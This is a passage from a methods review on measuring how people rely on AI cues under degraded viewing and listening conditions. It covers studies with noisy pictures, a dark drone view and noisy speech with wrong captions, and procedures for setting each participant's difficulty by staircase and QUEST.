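Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, used all 1,200 pictures at level 110. They chose that level because people label some, but not all, of the pictures correctly. Participants who chose freely among the 16 categories were right 76% of the time. The classifier was right on 84.8% of the pictures, close enough to the participants' accuracy for each to correct some of the other's mistakes. It supplied a list of possible labels rather than a single suggestion. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people.

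The average accuracy of 76% combines very different results on easy and hard pictures. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the pictures into five equal groups by difficulty and found that participants almost always got the easier ones right. If participants made no mistakes on the easiest two-fifths, they averaged only 60% on the rest. Errors by the assistant on the easy pictures would rarely mislead anyone, so a study of over-reliance needs to check whether the assistant's errors are on easy or hard pictures.

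*Barriers to AI Adoption*, the 2025 field experiment with hired online workers, used only levels 110 and 125. The workers' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, were right 55.3% of the time. In a companion experiment with the same kind of task, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), first answers were right only 46.8% of the time. The original data suggest that accuracy on an even mix of the two levels would be somewhat under 70%, well above both figures.

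The choice of pictures probably explains much of this gap, since the field experiment used 80 pictures that had proved hard in pilots. As in any answer-first study, participants may also have put less effort into their first answer. Either way, using the same noise level as an earlier paper doesn't guarantee the same unaided accuracy.

The AI was right 85% of the time in both 2025 experiments, far more often than the participants' first answers. Such a gap suits a study of under-reliance, by the same reasoning used to set targets for unaided accuracy, and both experiments studied people's reluctance to use AI when others can see them doing it. Among participants whose use of AI stayed private, the field workers switched to the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements and finished with 79.1% right. Those in the companion experiment, whose first answers were less accurate, switched in 79% of disagreements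 and finished with 80.9% right. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always used the AI's answer.

Almog also wanted a task in which extra effort would make little difference, so that expecting an observer wouldn't improve participants' first answers. Each additional ten seconds on a first answer was associated with 2.2 points lower accuracy. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't help, because the analysis controlled for noise level and participant but apparently not for the individual picture, and people spend longer on pictures they find hard.

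### AI help on noisy pictures

The car-or-truck experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues shows how to measure unaided accuracy alongside reliance. Each of the 132 participants sorted 256 noisy pictures in four rounds, each with 48 trials with AI help followed by 16 without. All participants saw the same pictures in a random order, so the researchers could compare aided and unaided answers to each picture, although no single person answered the same picture both ways.

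Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The screen listed all 16 categories and shaded the likely ones green, with darker green for greater confidence. Participants learned the right answer after every trial.

All three classifiers raised participants' accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than people, and better classifiers raised it more. Participants came close to a benchmark that counts a trial as correct whenever either the unaided person or the classifier is right. No one could reach that score just by choosing between the two answers, because they would always have to know which one to believe.

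A correct label can also change what participants see in a noisy picture. Someone who reads "bear" may look again and find the bear. *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes pictures on which this seems to happen. A wrong label could also lead people to see a truck that isn't there. If labels have these effects, the evidence from the picture is not independent of the label, although the formulas for an ideal participant assume that it is. An answer-first design at least records what participants saw before the label could influence them.

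Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that their participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. They compared participants' aided accuracy with the accuracy of copying every cue. The result is clear for the weakest classifier, where participants did better than they would have by copying. The scores were closer together for the two stronger classifiers, so accuracy distinguishes careful participants from copiers less well there. The shading and the feedback also made this assistant unusually easy to judge, so the result may not hold for a bare one-word cue from an assistant whose record participants never learn.

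A smaller weakness of the design is that each picture appeared at only one of the eight noise levels, so comparing levels also means comparing different sets of 32 pictures. *Barriers to AI Adoption* avoided this by choosing between its two levels at random each time a picture appeared. Each picture therefore had an accuracy at both levels, and the drop in accuracy from level 110 to level 125 could be seen for individual pictures.

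### A drone flight in the dark

Darkness is harder to describe exactly than phase noise. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying 25 meters above a landscape. They had to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. As an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button, and then rated their confidence. They knew that the AI was imperfect and that the final judgment was theirs.

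Each person completed three blocks of 50 objects in midday light and three in a simulated night, with 50% less light and the sun 9 degrees lower. The analysis covered 17 people. Baker and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether recordings of brain activity could protect a team from the AI's mistakes, so they combined the individual responses into thousands of simulated teams.

A headset is well suited to manipulating light because it shuts out the room and gives everyone the same screen. But readers can't tell from "50% less light" how hard the objects were to see, because halving the light on a whole scene halves the brightness of object and background alike and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Eyes adapt easily to a change of that size, and game engines can adjust exposure automatically. To repeat the condition, another laboratory would need to know how bright the objects and their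 background were as the headset displayed them. Baker and colleagues do report that people were slower and less accurate in the dimmer scene, so the change had some effect.

In the dark, with a wrong marker, participants averaged 43.5% accuracy. Baker and colleagues note that this is below the 50% expected from guessing, and they interpret it as automation bias under high workload. Testing that interpretation requires comparing accuracy across six cells, but the paper reports it for only two.

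| | No cue | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Not tested | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dark | Not tested | About 92% | 43.5% |

The empty cells matter because very different explanations fit the 43.5% accuracy. Wrong markers lowered accuracy by more than 36 points if participants in darkness would have been right 80% of the time without a marker, but by less than 12 if they would have been right only 55% of the time. And if accuracy with wrong markers was also about 44% in daylight, darkness did not contribute to the low accuracy. The daylight blocks also had markers, so the data for the daylight comparison should exist.

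Guessing is also the wrong standard when participants have a mostly reliable cue. Average accuracy in the dark was 84.5% over all trials, which implies that roughly 15% of the markers were wrong, or about 22 of each person's 150. The paper calls the AI deceptive, but an assistant that is usually right is worth following.

The two known cells allow a rough estimate of how often an ideal participant would have followed a wrong marker. Participants agreed with about 92% of correct markers and 56.5% of wrong ones. In the signal detection model, these rates correspond to a d' of about 1.2, or about 73% accuracy with no marker. An ideal participant with that sensitivity and an 85% reliable marker would follow about 79% of wrong markers. By this estimate, participants in the dark relied on the marker too little.

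The estimate assumes that participants knew how reliable the marker was, although they had been told only that it was imperfect. It also assumes that half the objects were targets, when 40% were, and that wrong markers fell on objects of ordinary difficulty. The estimate is too rough to establish that participants under-relied on the marker, but it shows that participants behaving sensibly could score below 50% on wrong-cue trials.

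The order of the blocks is another problem for comparing light levels. Every participant alternated between daylight and dark blocks, starting in daylight, so practice and fatigue could both affect the difference between the two. Baker and colleagues fixed the order so that they could combine people's responses to identical trials, which was reasonable for comparing ways of pooling a team's decisions.

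### Is darkness workload?

Baker and colleagues call the dark blocks "high workload" and treat the slower, less accurate responses as confirmation. Workload usually means the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Counting tones while sorting clear pictures creates a high workload without reducing the visual evidence. Darkening the pictures does reduce the evidence, and participants may work harder or simply guess. Both changes would make responses slower and less accurate, so those results can't show whether the dark blocks raised workload.

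The distinction changes what counts as over-reliance. When the picture contains less information, an ideal participant gives the cue more weight, so following more wrong cues may be good judgment. A participant who follows more wrong cues because they are too busy to examine a clear picture is failing to use available evidence. That may still be a sensible use of limited attention, but it is a different behavior, and a designer would address it by reducing the other demands, since brighter light would not help.

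Baker and colleagues use brain recordings to argue that participants in the dark did see enough to tell targets from non-targets. When participants followed a wrong marker, electrical activity toward the back of the head still differed between the two, which the researchers take as a sign that vision had registered the correct answer and a later stage of processing had overridden it. However, on trials with a wrong marker, every target was marked blue and every non-target red, so the difference in brain activity could be partly a response to color.

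The study did not ask participants to rate their mental effort after each block or give them a simple second task whose score falls when people have little attention to spare. Either measure would have helped separate the effects of darkness and workload. Baker and colleagues' 2026 study of cue timing also can't separate them, because the scene was dark in every block.

Adding most of the missing comparison would have taken about 16 more minutes of each participant's time. The marker already turned white for its last half second to warn that time was running out. One extra block at each light level, with a marker that stayed white throughout, would have measured unaided accuracy while still drawing attention to the object. With 17 participants and 50 objects per block, this would have produced 850 unaided answers in daylight and 850 in the dark.

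## Degrading what participants hear

A participant in a listening task might hear "He sold the truck" through a hiss while the caption reads "He sold the car", and then type the words they heard. Researchers can set the difficulty much as they do with pictures. But a caption can change which words a listener hears, so a participant who agrees with a wrong caption may never have decided to trust it.

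### Ways to mask speech

Speech-shaped noise is a steady hiss with the same average mix of low and high frequencies as speech. It hides speech because both have energy at the same frequencies at the same time, which is called energetic masking. Babble is a recording of several people talking at once. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* (Van Os, Kray and Demberg, 2021) used babble in which no single voice was understandable. When background speech is intelligible, listeners may also attach sounds from the wrong voice to the speech they are trying to follow.

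Experimenters can also remove parts of the speech itself. Smith and Fogerty (2023), in *The effect of modality onset asynchrony and processing time*, switched between speech and noise about eight times a second, leaving half of each sentence. Each gap lasted about 60 milliseconds, shorter than most words, so listeners lost part of nearly every word but rarely a whole one.

*Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013) used noise vocoding, which splits speech into frequency bands and fills each band with noise that rises and falls in loudness as the speech did. In the pilot, listeners identified 3% of single words with two bands, 17% with four and 68% with eight. Vocoding gives coarser control than added noise because the number of bands must be a whole number.

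With added noise, the experimenter sets the difficulty through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(speech amplitude / noise amplitude)

At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally strong. At 6 dB the speech has about twice the amplitude of the noise, and at −3 dB the noise has about 1.4 times the amplitude of the speech.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is easier to preserve in an online experiment than the contrast of a picture. A participant who turns up the volume makes the speech and the noise louder together, so the SNR in the file stays the same. Cheap speakers and noisy rooms still affect what participants hear, so experimenters often ask them to wear headphones.

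Two recordings with the same SNR can differ in difficulty. The ratio is an average over the whole clip, so a stressed word may be easy to hear while a mumbled one is inaudible. Difficulty also depends on the type of sound. Van Os and colleagues point out that noise easily hides the short burst of a consonant such as "p" or "t", whereas vowels are longer and steadier. So a caption that swaps "tall" for "call" will usually be harder to catch than one that swaps "cool" for "call".

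### Why the cue is usually text

A spoken cue would compete with the speech in the task. Text avoids this, and most people have used captions on television or in video calls. As with pictures, preparing the cues from the clean original keeps them equally reliable at every noise level, whereas a real speech recognizer would make more mistakes on noisier audio.

Degraded text can also help people understand degraded speech. Smith and Fogerty covered half of each written sentence with black bars, in the same rhythm as the noise in the speech. Their 20 listeners recognized more words from the two together than from either alone, if they had time to combine them. When they had to repeat the sentence while it was still playing, the benefit appeared only when they tried again afterwards.

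Unlike a one-word label, a caption can be partly wrong. The designer therefore has to decide whether to define cue reliability per word or per sentence, and which words to test participants on.

### How much listeners hear without help

In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington measured how well people transcribe noisy speech without assistance. The 135 participants, recruited online across the UK, each heard 24 short extracts from mock police interviews, eight at each of three levels of speech-shaped noise. Harrington compared their transcripts word by word with a transcript of the clean recordings. The last column below roughly converts the results to a two-choice task, assuming that a participant either hears the tested word or guesses between two options.

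| SNR | Words correct | Omissions, as a share of errors | Wrong words, as a share of errors | Approximate accuracy with two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 84.4% | 57% | 34% | 92% |
| 0 dB | 69.2% | 64% | 30% | 85% |
| −3 dB | 49.4% | 73% | 23% | 75% |

The conversion matters because the same recording can be easy or hard depending on the question. At 0 dB, participants would choose correctly between "car" and "truck" about 85% of the time. They would get five words in a row right about 16% of the time if errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below the 69% for a single word.

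If the cue is right 80% of the time in a two-choice task, the target of 85% to 90% for an error-catching study corresponds to an SNR between 0 and about 4 dB. The target of 65% to 70% for a study of under-reliance would require an SNR below −4 dB. These levels are starting points for a pilot. Two options that sound alike would be harder to tell apart than the conversion assumes, and two that sound very different would be easier, since hearing even a fragment of the word could be enough to identify it.

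Small changes in SNR also have larger effects at low SNRs. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points per decibel between 6 and 0 dB and by about 6.6 between 0 and −3 dB. A designer working near −3 dB therefore needs to test levels a decibel or less apart. These listeners could replay each clip as often as they liked, so accuracy at the same SNR will probably be lower in a study that plays each clip once.

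The kind of error matters as much as the number. From Harrington's figures, listeners at 6 dB left out about 10 of every 100 spoken words and replaced about 6 with other words. At −3 dB they left out about 39 and replaced about 12. Harrington takes the growing share of omissions as a sign that listeners become more cautious in heavy noise and leave words out rather than guess. But at least one listener still guessed, writing "It's hard when you spend all day working" for a sentence about never getting to know the people who work somewhere.

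A participant who didn't hear a word has nothing to compare with the caption, so if they write down the caption's wrong word, they are filling a gap with the only information available. A participant who heard "truck" but wrote "car" because the caption said so has discarded their own evidence. At −3 dB, blanks outnumber replacements by about three to one, so most agreement with wrong captions at that level could be gap-filling. A forced choice can't distinguish the two cases, because participants who heard nothing still have to press a button. Offering an "I couldn't hear it" option before the caption appears would separate them.

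In answer-first designs that use speech, participants can improve their answers without any cue. Smith and Fogerty asked for every sentence twice, without replaying it or saying whether the first attempt was right, and the second attempts contained fewer word errors. Among participants who had first responded while listening, omissions fell and wrong words replaced them as the most common error, rising from 17% to 54% of word errors. People evidently keep working out a sentence after it ends. An experimenter who attributes every change between the first and second answers to the cue will therefore overestimate its influence, so some trials should ask for a second answer with no cue in between.

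### Wrong captions in noise

If noise makes people depend more on captions, correct captions should help more in noise and wrong ones should do more harm. Two studies by overlapping teams each tested a different half of this prediction by measuring memory for sentences.

*Text Captioning Buffers Against the Effects of Background Noise and Hearing Loss* (Payne, Silcox and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 young adults' memory for sentences played in quiet, at 7 dB and at 3 dB, with and without captions. Noise harmed memory less with captions. The same was true for 31 adults aged 61 to 80, and captions also reduced the harm from hearing loss.

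Crandell, Silcox and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Captioning Errors, Background Noise, and Hearing Loss on Memory*, then added errors to the captions. Each faulty caption had a substituted, missing or added word, the three kinds of mistake that speech recognizers make. Noise and caption errors each impaired memory, and a single wrong word was enough to impair it. The two effects were additive in both young and older adults.

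Suppose that people remember 90% of a sentence heard in quiet with a correct caption, and that noise alone lowers this by 10 points and a caption error alone lowers it by 5. If the effects are additive, people with both will remember 75%. If noise makes people rely more on the caption, the error should lower their score by more than 5 points in noise, to below 75%.

Additivity is therefore evidence that noise does not increase dependence on captions. It also does not fit well with the ideal participant, who follows more wrong cues as the audio gets worse. But there are several reasons not to give this result much weight.

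Memory is an indirect measure of what people believed at the time. In quiet, a listener may notice that the caption and the speech disagree, and the distraction may harm memory even if they reject the wrong word. In noise, they may notice the mismatch less often and accept the wrong word more often. Memory could then suffer equally in both conditions even though reliance differed. The caption's other words are also still correct and help more in noise, which could mask greater harm from the wrong word.

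In a balanced design, the difference between two effects has about twice the standard error of their average, so an experiment large enough to detect harm from caption errors may be too small to detect that they do more harm in noise. Whether the effects of noise and caption errors add up also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 70% to 60% are equal in percentage points, but the first is nearly twice as large in log-odds, the scale that many analyses of accuracy use.

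But Crandell and colleagues also found that caption errors did the most harm to older adults with poorer hearing, which they read as a possible sign that these people rely more on captions. People who have lived with hearing loss for years have had time to learn that captions help, while young adults in a laboratory have had only a few minutes of noise. If that explains the difference, a short experiment with added noise may understate how much people who always hear poorly rely on captions. However, age and hearing loss were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

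### Planting errors in captions

A more direct test is to ask people to write down what they heard and check whether they wrote the words in the audio or those in the caption. Li (2025), in *Listen or Read?*, did this with 64 Chinese university students, 31 with low English proficiency and 33 with high. Li added no noise, so the difficulty came from the listeners' command of English.

Each student watched two captioned videos, one with a single speaker and one with several. Each video stopped 20 times, and each time the students wrote the last four or five words of the sentence. At half of the stops, Li had added, dropped or replaced a word in the caption. For example, "They were smart and fun" became "They were smart and funny". The altered captions still made sense. Li told the students to put listening ahead of reading and to write only what they had heard.

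| Answers at the 20 altered captions | Low proficiency | High proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the caption | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Matched the audio | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Matched neither | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Even the proficient students wrote the caption's version a third of the time, against their instructions. Both groups followed more altered captions in the video with several speakers. The low-proficiency group followed 6.1 out of 10 rather than 4.9, and the proficient group followed 3.7 rather than 3.1. Li attributes this to the scene's greater complexity. But that video always came second and had different content, so fatigue or harder dialogue could also explain the increase.

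Planted errors have an advantage over one-word labels because each answer matches the audio, the caption or neither, and few people would write "funny" by accident. Li set aside the answers that matched neither, calling them rare, but they made up almost a fifth of the low-proficiency group's answers. Many were probably words the students failed to hear or remember, and their number is a useful measure of difficulty.

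Li never measured unaided accuracy on the same sentences, so it is unclear how often these students could have heard the difference between "for 10 years" and "for over 10 years" without captions. A low-proficiency student who missed "over" and wrote the caption's words may have relied on the caption, or may have heard the same words the caption showed. The two groups also watched different videos, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of proficiency from that of the material. A third group at each level, watching without captions, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

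### Hearing a phrase that someone made up

In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2017) tested how much a written suggestion can change what listeners hear in an almost unintelligible recording. The audio was one minute of a secret recording from an Australian murder trial. A detective had transcribed part of it as "At the start we made a pact", and the phrase helped to secure a conviction. Research before Fraser's study had shown that the transcription was wrong.

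The 76 participants, all native English speakers with good hearing, first transcribed the minute of audio with no suggestions, listening as often as they liked. In the third quarter, 93% wrote "money", but their transcripts otherwise had little in common. Fraser then randomly split them into two groups and asked each to listen again and see if they could find a phrase. One group got the detective's phrase, and the other got "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser had made up because some syllables in the second quarter vaguely suggested it. Finally, participants could transcribe the recording again if they wished.

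| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it before any suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Definitely heard it when asked to find it | 25 of 37 (68%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| Thought they heard it | 12 of 37 (32%) | 5 of 39 (13%) |
| Wrote it in the second transcript | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |

Every participant who received the made-up phrase reported hearing it in the expected place. The suggestion also affected what they reported hearing elsewhere in the recording. In the first quarter, 37% of this group now wrote "bank", compared with 3% originally. Several said they could hear more now that they knew what the conversation was about.

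The instruction surely contributed. Asking people to locate a phrase implies that it is there, and someone who can't find it may feel that they have failed the task. But the group given the detective's phrase had the same instruction, and only 11 of 39 heard the phrase where it was supposed to be, so the instruction alone can't account for a rate of 100%. The phrase also had to fit the sound, and 19 people had already written "bank account" in that place without "Adelaide".

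The second transcripts are another check, because participants were asked only to write what they heard, not to find anything. The rate for the made-up phrase fell to 80%, though seven of the 37 people had dropped out by then. Listening again also had an effect without any suggestion, since 4 of the 31 people (13%) in the other group wrote the full phrase "Adelaide bank account" in their second transcript. The fairest estimate of what the suggestion and its instruction added is therefore the difference between 80% and 13%.

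An experimenter could separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the instruction by telling some participants that a computer produced the phrase and was often wrong, then asking whether they agreed. Testing a phrase that fits no part of the recording would show how many people claim to hear anything they are asked to find.

Nobody knows what the speaker said. Fraser argues that "Adelaide bank account" is wrong because it does not account for the syllables around it, and 23 of the 24 people who wrote it gave no words before or after it. That is a good argument in a courtroom, but researchers studying reliance need to be certain which cues are wrong, so they need a clean original recording. With audio this poor, unaided listeners' accuracy is also close to the lowest possible level.

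### When the cue changes what people hear

Fraser's participants might have heard the phrase, or they might have heard the same mumble as before and decided the phrase was a reasonable interpretation of it. Sohoglu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by varying when listeners saw text. In their first experiment, 19 listeners rated the clarity of vocoded words from 1 to 8. A screen showed the same word, a different word or a row of x's before or after each spoken word.

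Compared with the x's, matching text made words sound clearer, and a different word made them sound less clear. The effect was strongest when the text came 800 milliseconds before the speech and weaker when it came 800 milliseconds after the speech began. In a second experiment with finer timing steps, the effect declined once the text appeared more than 120 milliseconds after the start of the word. Memory for raw sound lasts only about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the researchers concluded that text changes how the brain processes the sound while it is still available. If people combined the text and the sound only when choosing a rating, text that arrived a little late should have worked just as well.

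Other researchers had interpreted such effects as decisions, because text changed listeners' bias toward reporting a match and not their sensitivity. Sohoglu and colleagues reply that signal detection theory can't settle the question, because the same shift in bias can arise early, in hearing, or late, in deciding. The formulas for an ideal participant have the same limit. They describe how often a listener should agree with a cue, but not whether the cue changed what the listener heard or only how they answered. Later brain recordings support an early effect. Sohoglu and Davis (2020), in *Rapid computations of spectrotemporal prediction error support perception of degraded speech*, found that written text changed how brain activity represented the sound of the next word, and that this change depended on how clear the speech was.

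In these experiments a wrong word made speech sound less clear, whereas Fraser's made-up phrase seemed to make it clearer, probably because the phrase sounded more like the speech. Sohoglu and colleagues paired words at random, so most of their wrong words sounded nothing like the speech, and their third experiment traced the effect of text to the sounds it shared with the speech. A wrong caption that resembles the speech can pass as a correct one. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) found that about a quarter of a speech recognizer's wrong words made sense in context and sounded like the real ones but changed the meaning. The researchers missed several of the recognizer's errors in their first rounds of checking, although the recordings were clear and they had extensive phonetic training. They attribute this to the transcript's influence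 on their hearing, but inattention could have had the same result.

Van Os and colleagues argue that listeners choose a word by combining how likely it was beforehand with how well it fits the sound. Noise makes many words fit about equally well, so the choice depends mostly on expectation, just as touch influenced judgments of height more when sight got worse. If someone says "He buys the bar" in a noisy room, hearing "car" is a sensible mistake. A caption that is usually right creates an even stronger expectation.

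Participants can therefore give the caption's word for different reasons. One hears "bar", sees "car" and defers to the caption. Another hears nothing and fills the gap from the caption. A third reads "car" and hears "car". All three agree with the wrong caption, but only the first overruled their own evidence. The third may not realize that the caption played any part, and may be very sure of the answer. Van Os and colleagues review experiments on this effect, called "false hearing", in which people, especially older adults, were highly confident that they had heard a word nobody had spoken.

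What a study can recommend depends on whether participants defer to a wrong caption or mishear the sound because of it. A warning that captions are sometimes wrong may help a participant who defers. But someone who has heard "car" because the caption said "car" will check the caption against the sound and find that they agree. That check adds little, because the caption influenced what they heard. Treating the two as independent evidence is a version of correlation neglect in which the correlation arises in the listener's own perception. Calling this over-reliance implies that the participant should have rejected the caption, although by then they may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

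An answer-first design limits how much the caption can change what participants hear, because the raw sound has mostly faded from their memory by the time the caption appears. The caption can still change their second answer, but mostly by changing their decision. This limit disappears if participants can replay the clip with the caption in view, as Fraser's participants could replay the recording with the phrase in mind. An answer-first study should therefore block replays after the caption appears, or at least log them.

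A study of live captions may need to present captions and speech together, since people use them that way. The experimenter can play some of the same sentences without captions to other participants, and ask everyone to report separately what they heard and what they think the speaker said. Suppose the speaker says "bar" and the caption reads "car". Someone who reports hearing "bar" but answers "car" has deferred to the caption. Someone who reports "car" both times may have misheard the word because of the caption, and the uncaptioned group shows how often people would have misheard it anyway.

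## Setting the difficulty for each participant

Two people who hear the same recording through the same noise can differ greatly in how much they understand. To give them the same unaided accuracy, an experimenter has to find the noise level for each person separately. The methods come from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and they work for pictures as well as sounds.

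### The psychometric function

A psychometric function is a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the share of correct answers. A common version is:

Accuracy = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here x is the stimulus level, such as the SNR in decibels. Four other numbers fix the curve.

- The guess rate, γ, is accuracy when the participant perceives nothing. In forced-choice tasks, Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, set it to one divided by the number of options, which is 0.5 for car or truck.
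- The lapse rate, λ, covers errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as pressing the wrong button. If λ is 0.02, accuracy levels off at 98% however clear the sound is.
- The midpoint, α, is the level at which accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
- The slope, β, determines how quickly accuracy rises around the midpoint.

Suppose two listeners, Ana and Ben, both have a guess rate of 0.5, a lapse rate of 0.02 and a slope of 0.5 per decibel. Ana's midpoint is 0 dB and Ben's is 3 dB.

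| SNR | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 dB | 59% | 52% |
| 0 dB | 74% | 59% |
| 3 dB | 89% | 74% |
| 6 dB | 96% | 89% |

Ana reaches 75% correct at about 0.17 dB. Ben scores about 59% at that level and would need about 3.17 dB to match her. If both work at 0.17 dB with a cue that is right 80% of the time, an ideal participant with Ana's ability would follow about 64% of wrong cues, and one with Ben's ability would follow over 99%. Ben would look far more gullible than Ana even if both used the cue as well as possible.

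Ben would also find it harder than Ana to learn how good the assistant is. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) points out that people who get no feedback can still judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. If a participant is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree on a proportion ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of two-choice trials. Ana would agree with an 80% accurate assistant on 65% of trials and with a 60% accurate one on 55%. Ben would agree with them on 56% and 52% of trials, so he would need about seven times as many trials as Ana to tell the two assistants apart.

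### Estimating the curve in a pilot

In the method of constants, the experimenter chooses several stimulus levels in advance, presents them in random order and fits a curve to the answers. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the levels should span roughly the middle 80% of the curve's rise. For Ana that means about −4 to 4 dB, and a pilot that also covers Ben should go up to about 7 dB. In the pilot, participants do the task without an assistant, but everything else should match the final experiment.

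A pilot of this kind needs many trials. Levitt warns that slope estimates from small samples vary widely, and *QuestDemo*, the guide to Psychtoolbox, a widely used set of programs for such experiments, suggests about 100 trials at each of several levels. Few participants will complete that many, so experimenters often pool answers from many people. The pooled curve rises more gently than the individual curves because people have different midpoints. The same caution applies to Harrington's listening results.

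Careless errors can distort the fit too. If the experimenter assumes a lapse rate of zero and a participant presses the wrong button on a very easy trial, the curve must bend to fit that one error. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* avoids this by letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.1 during fitting.

### An adaptive staircase

A staircase finds one point on a person's curve without measuring the rest. In the most common version, two correct answers in a row make the task harder and one error makes it easier.

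Suppose Ana starts at 8 dB with steps of 4 dB. She gets two trials right, so the level drops to 4 dB, then to 0 dB after two more correct answers. She gets the next trial right but the one after it wrong, so the level rises to 4 dB. This change of direction is called a reversal. After a few reversals, the experimenter switches to steps of 1 dB, and the level moves up and down around a stable value. The experimenter averages the levels at the later reversals to get the estimate.

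Levitt explains that the staircase settles where the level is equally likely to go down or up. If a participant answers correctly with probability p at some level, they get two in a row right, and the level goes down, with probability p². The two directions are equally likely when p² = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.707. Requiring three or four correct answers in a row raises the accuracy at which the staircase settles.

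| Correct answers needed to make the task harder | Accuracy where the staircase settles | Level for Ana | Ideal agreement with wrong cues from an 80% reliable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | −0.6 dB | 77% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 0.9 dB | 51% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 1.8 dB | 38% |

The two-correct rule therefore suits a study of under-reliance much better than a study of whether people catch the assistant's errors. For any other target accuracy p, the experimenter can change the difficulty after every trial in unequal steps. The step after an error should be p/(1 − p) times the step after a correct answer, or three times for a target of 75% and seven times for 87.5%.

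*PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* (Grassi, Felline and colleagues, 2024) gives typical settings for hearing research. The staircase starts with easy trials, so that participants understand the task, and runs for 12 to 16 reversals, with large steps for at least the first four. An initial step that is too small does more harm than one that is too large. By Levitt's figures, a first step of twice the best size reduces the procedure's efficiency by 25%, whereas one of half the best size eliminates nearly all of it. Levitt also recommends randomly mixing trials from two staircases, because participants who work out the rule can anticipate the next level.

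### QUEST

A staircase sets each difficulty level from the participant's last few answers, while QUEST, a Bayesian method that Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all the answers so far. Psychtoolbox includes an implementation of QUEST.

1. The experimenter enters a guess at the participant's threshold, the level that gives the target accuracy, and a standard deviation for how far off the guess might be. Both can come from the pilot.
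2. The program calculates a good level for the next trial, usually close to its current estimate of the threshold.
3. The participant answers, and the program updates the probability of every possible threshold.
4. After about 40 trials, the mean of the remaining distribution is the estimate.

Suppose the program allows only two possibilities, that a new participant hears like Ana or like Ben, and initially gives each a probability of 50%. It plays a word at 0.17 dB, which someone like Ana would get right 75% of the time and someone like Ben 59% of the time. A correct answer raises the probability of "like Ana" to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.59), or 56%. An error would raise the probability of "like Ben" to 62%. The procedure takes dozens of trials because one answer changes the probabilities only a little.

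The experimenter has to supply the slope, and the default may be wrong for the task. QUEST data are poor for estimating the slope because most trials fall near the threshold. *jsQUEST*, a version for online experiments, has a default slope of 3.5 on a scale where one unit is a tenfold change in intensity. For sound amplitude, one unit is 20 dB, so an experimenter who enters decibels without dividing by 20 will be using a curve 20 times too steep. The default target is 82% correct, which the experimenter can change.

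With photographs, the experimenter may have only a few prepared noise levels. Psychtoolbox lets the experimenter show the nearest available level and enter the one actually used. Photographs also differ in difficulty at the same noise level, which adds error to the estimate. The calibration photographs should be a random sample of the same kind as those in the main task, and no photograph should appear in both.

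### How precise a personal level is

In 40 trials at 75% accuracy, a person's score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Ana's curve rises by about 6 points per decibel at that accuracy, so an estimate of her level from 40 trials has a standard error of about 1.1 dB. If the estimate is off by that much, her true accuracy will be 69% or 81% instead of 75%, and her ideal agreement with wrong cues will be 83% or 45%, respectively, instead of 64%.

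Personal levels are therefore worth setting only if people differ by more than the calibration error. If midpoints in the pilot have a standard deviation of 1 dB, a 40-trial staircase adds about as much variation as it removes. QUEST does better here if its starting guess reflects the real spread, because its estimate then stays near the group average unless the participant's answers are good evidence for a different value.

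Grassi and colleagues provide some evidence of how repeatable staircase results are under good conditions. In a soundproof booth, 24 listeners compared the pitch of tones, completing four staircases in each of two programs. The averages from the two programs correlated at 0.81. Repeatability is likely to be lower in an online reliance study with one short staircase per person.

Inattention causes a different kind of error. Suppose Cara hears as well as Ana but loses concentration on 40% of trials and guesses. Her accuracy can never exceed 80%, and she needs about 3.2 dB to reach 75%, almost the same level as Ben. Yet at that level she is right about 92% of the time when listening, so she could catch many wrong cues that Ben could not. Twenty very easy trials would tell them apart, since Ben would miss almost none and Cara about four. The simulations in *Psychophysics with children* show that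 lapses bias both staircases and QUEST, and that fitting a full curve to the same answers afterwards reduces the bias.

### One level, personal levels or several levels

| Design | What it holds constant | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| One level for everyone | The stimulus | Willingness to follow the assistant with ability to do the task |
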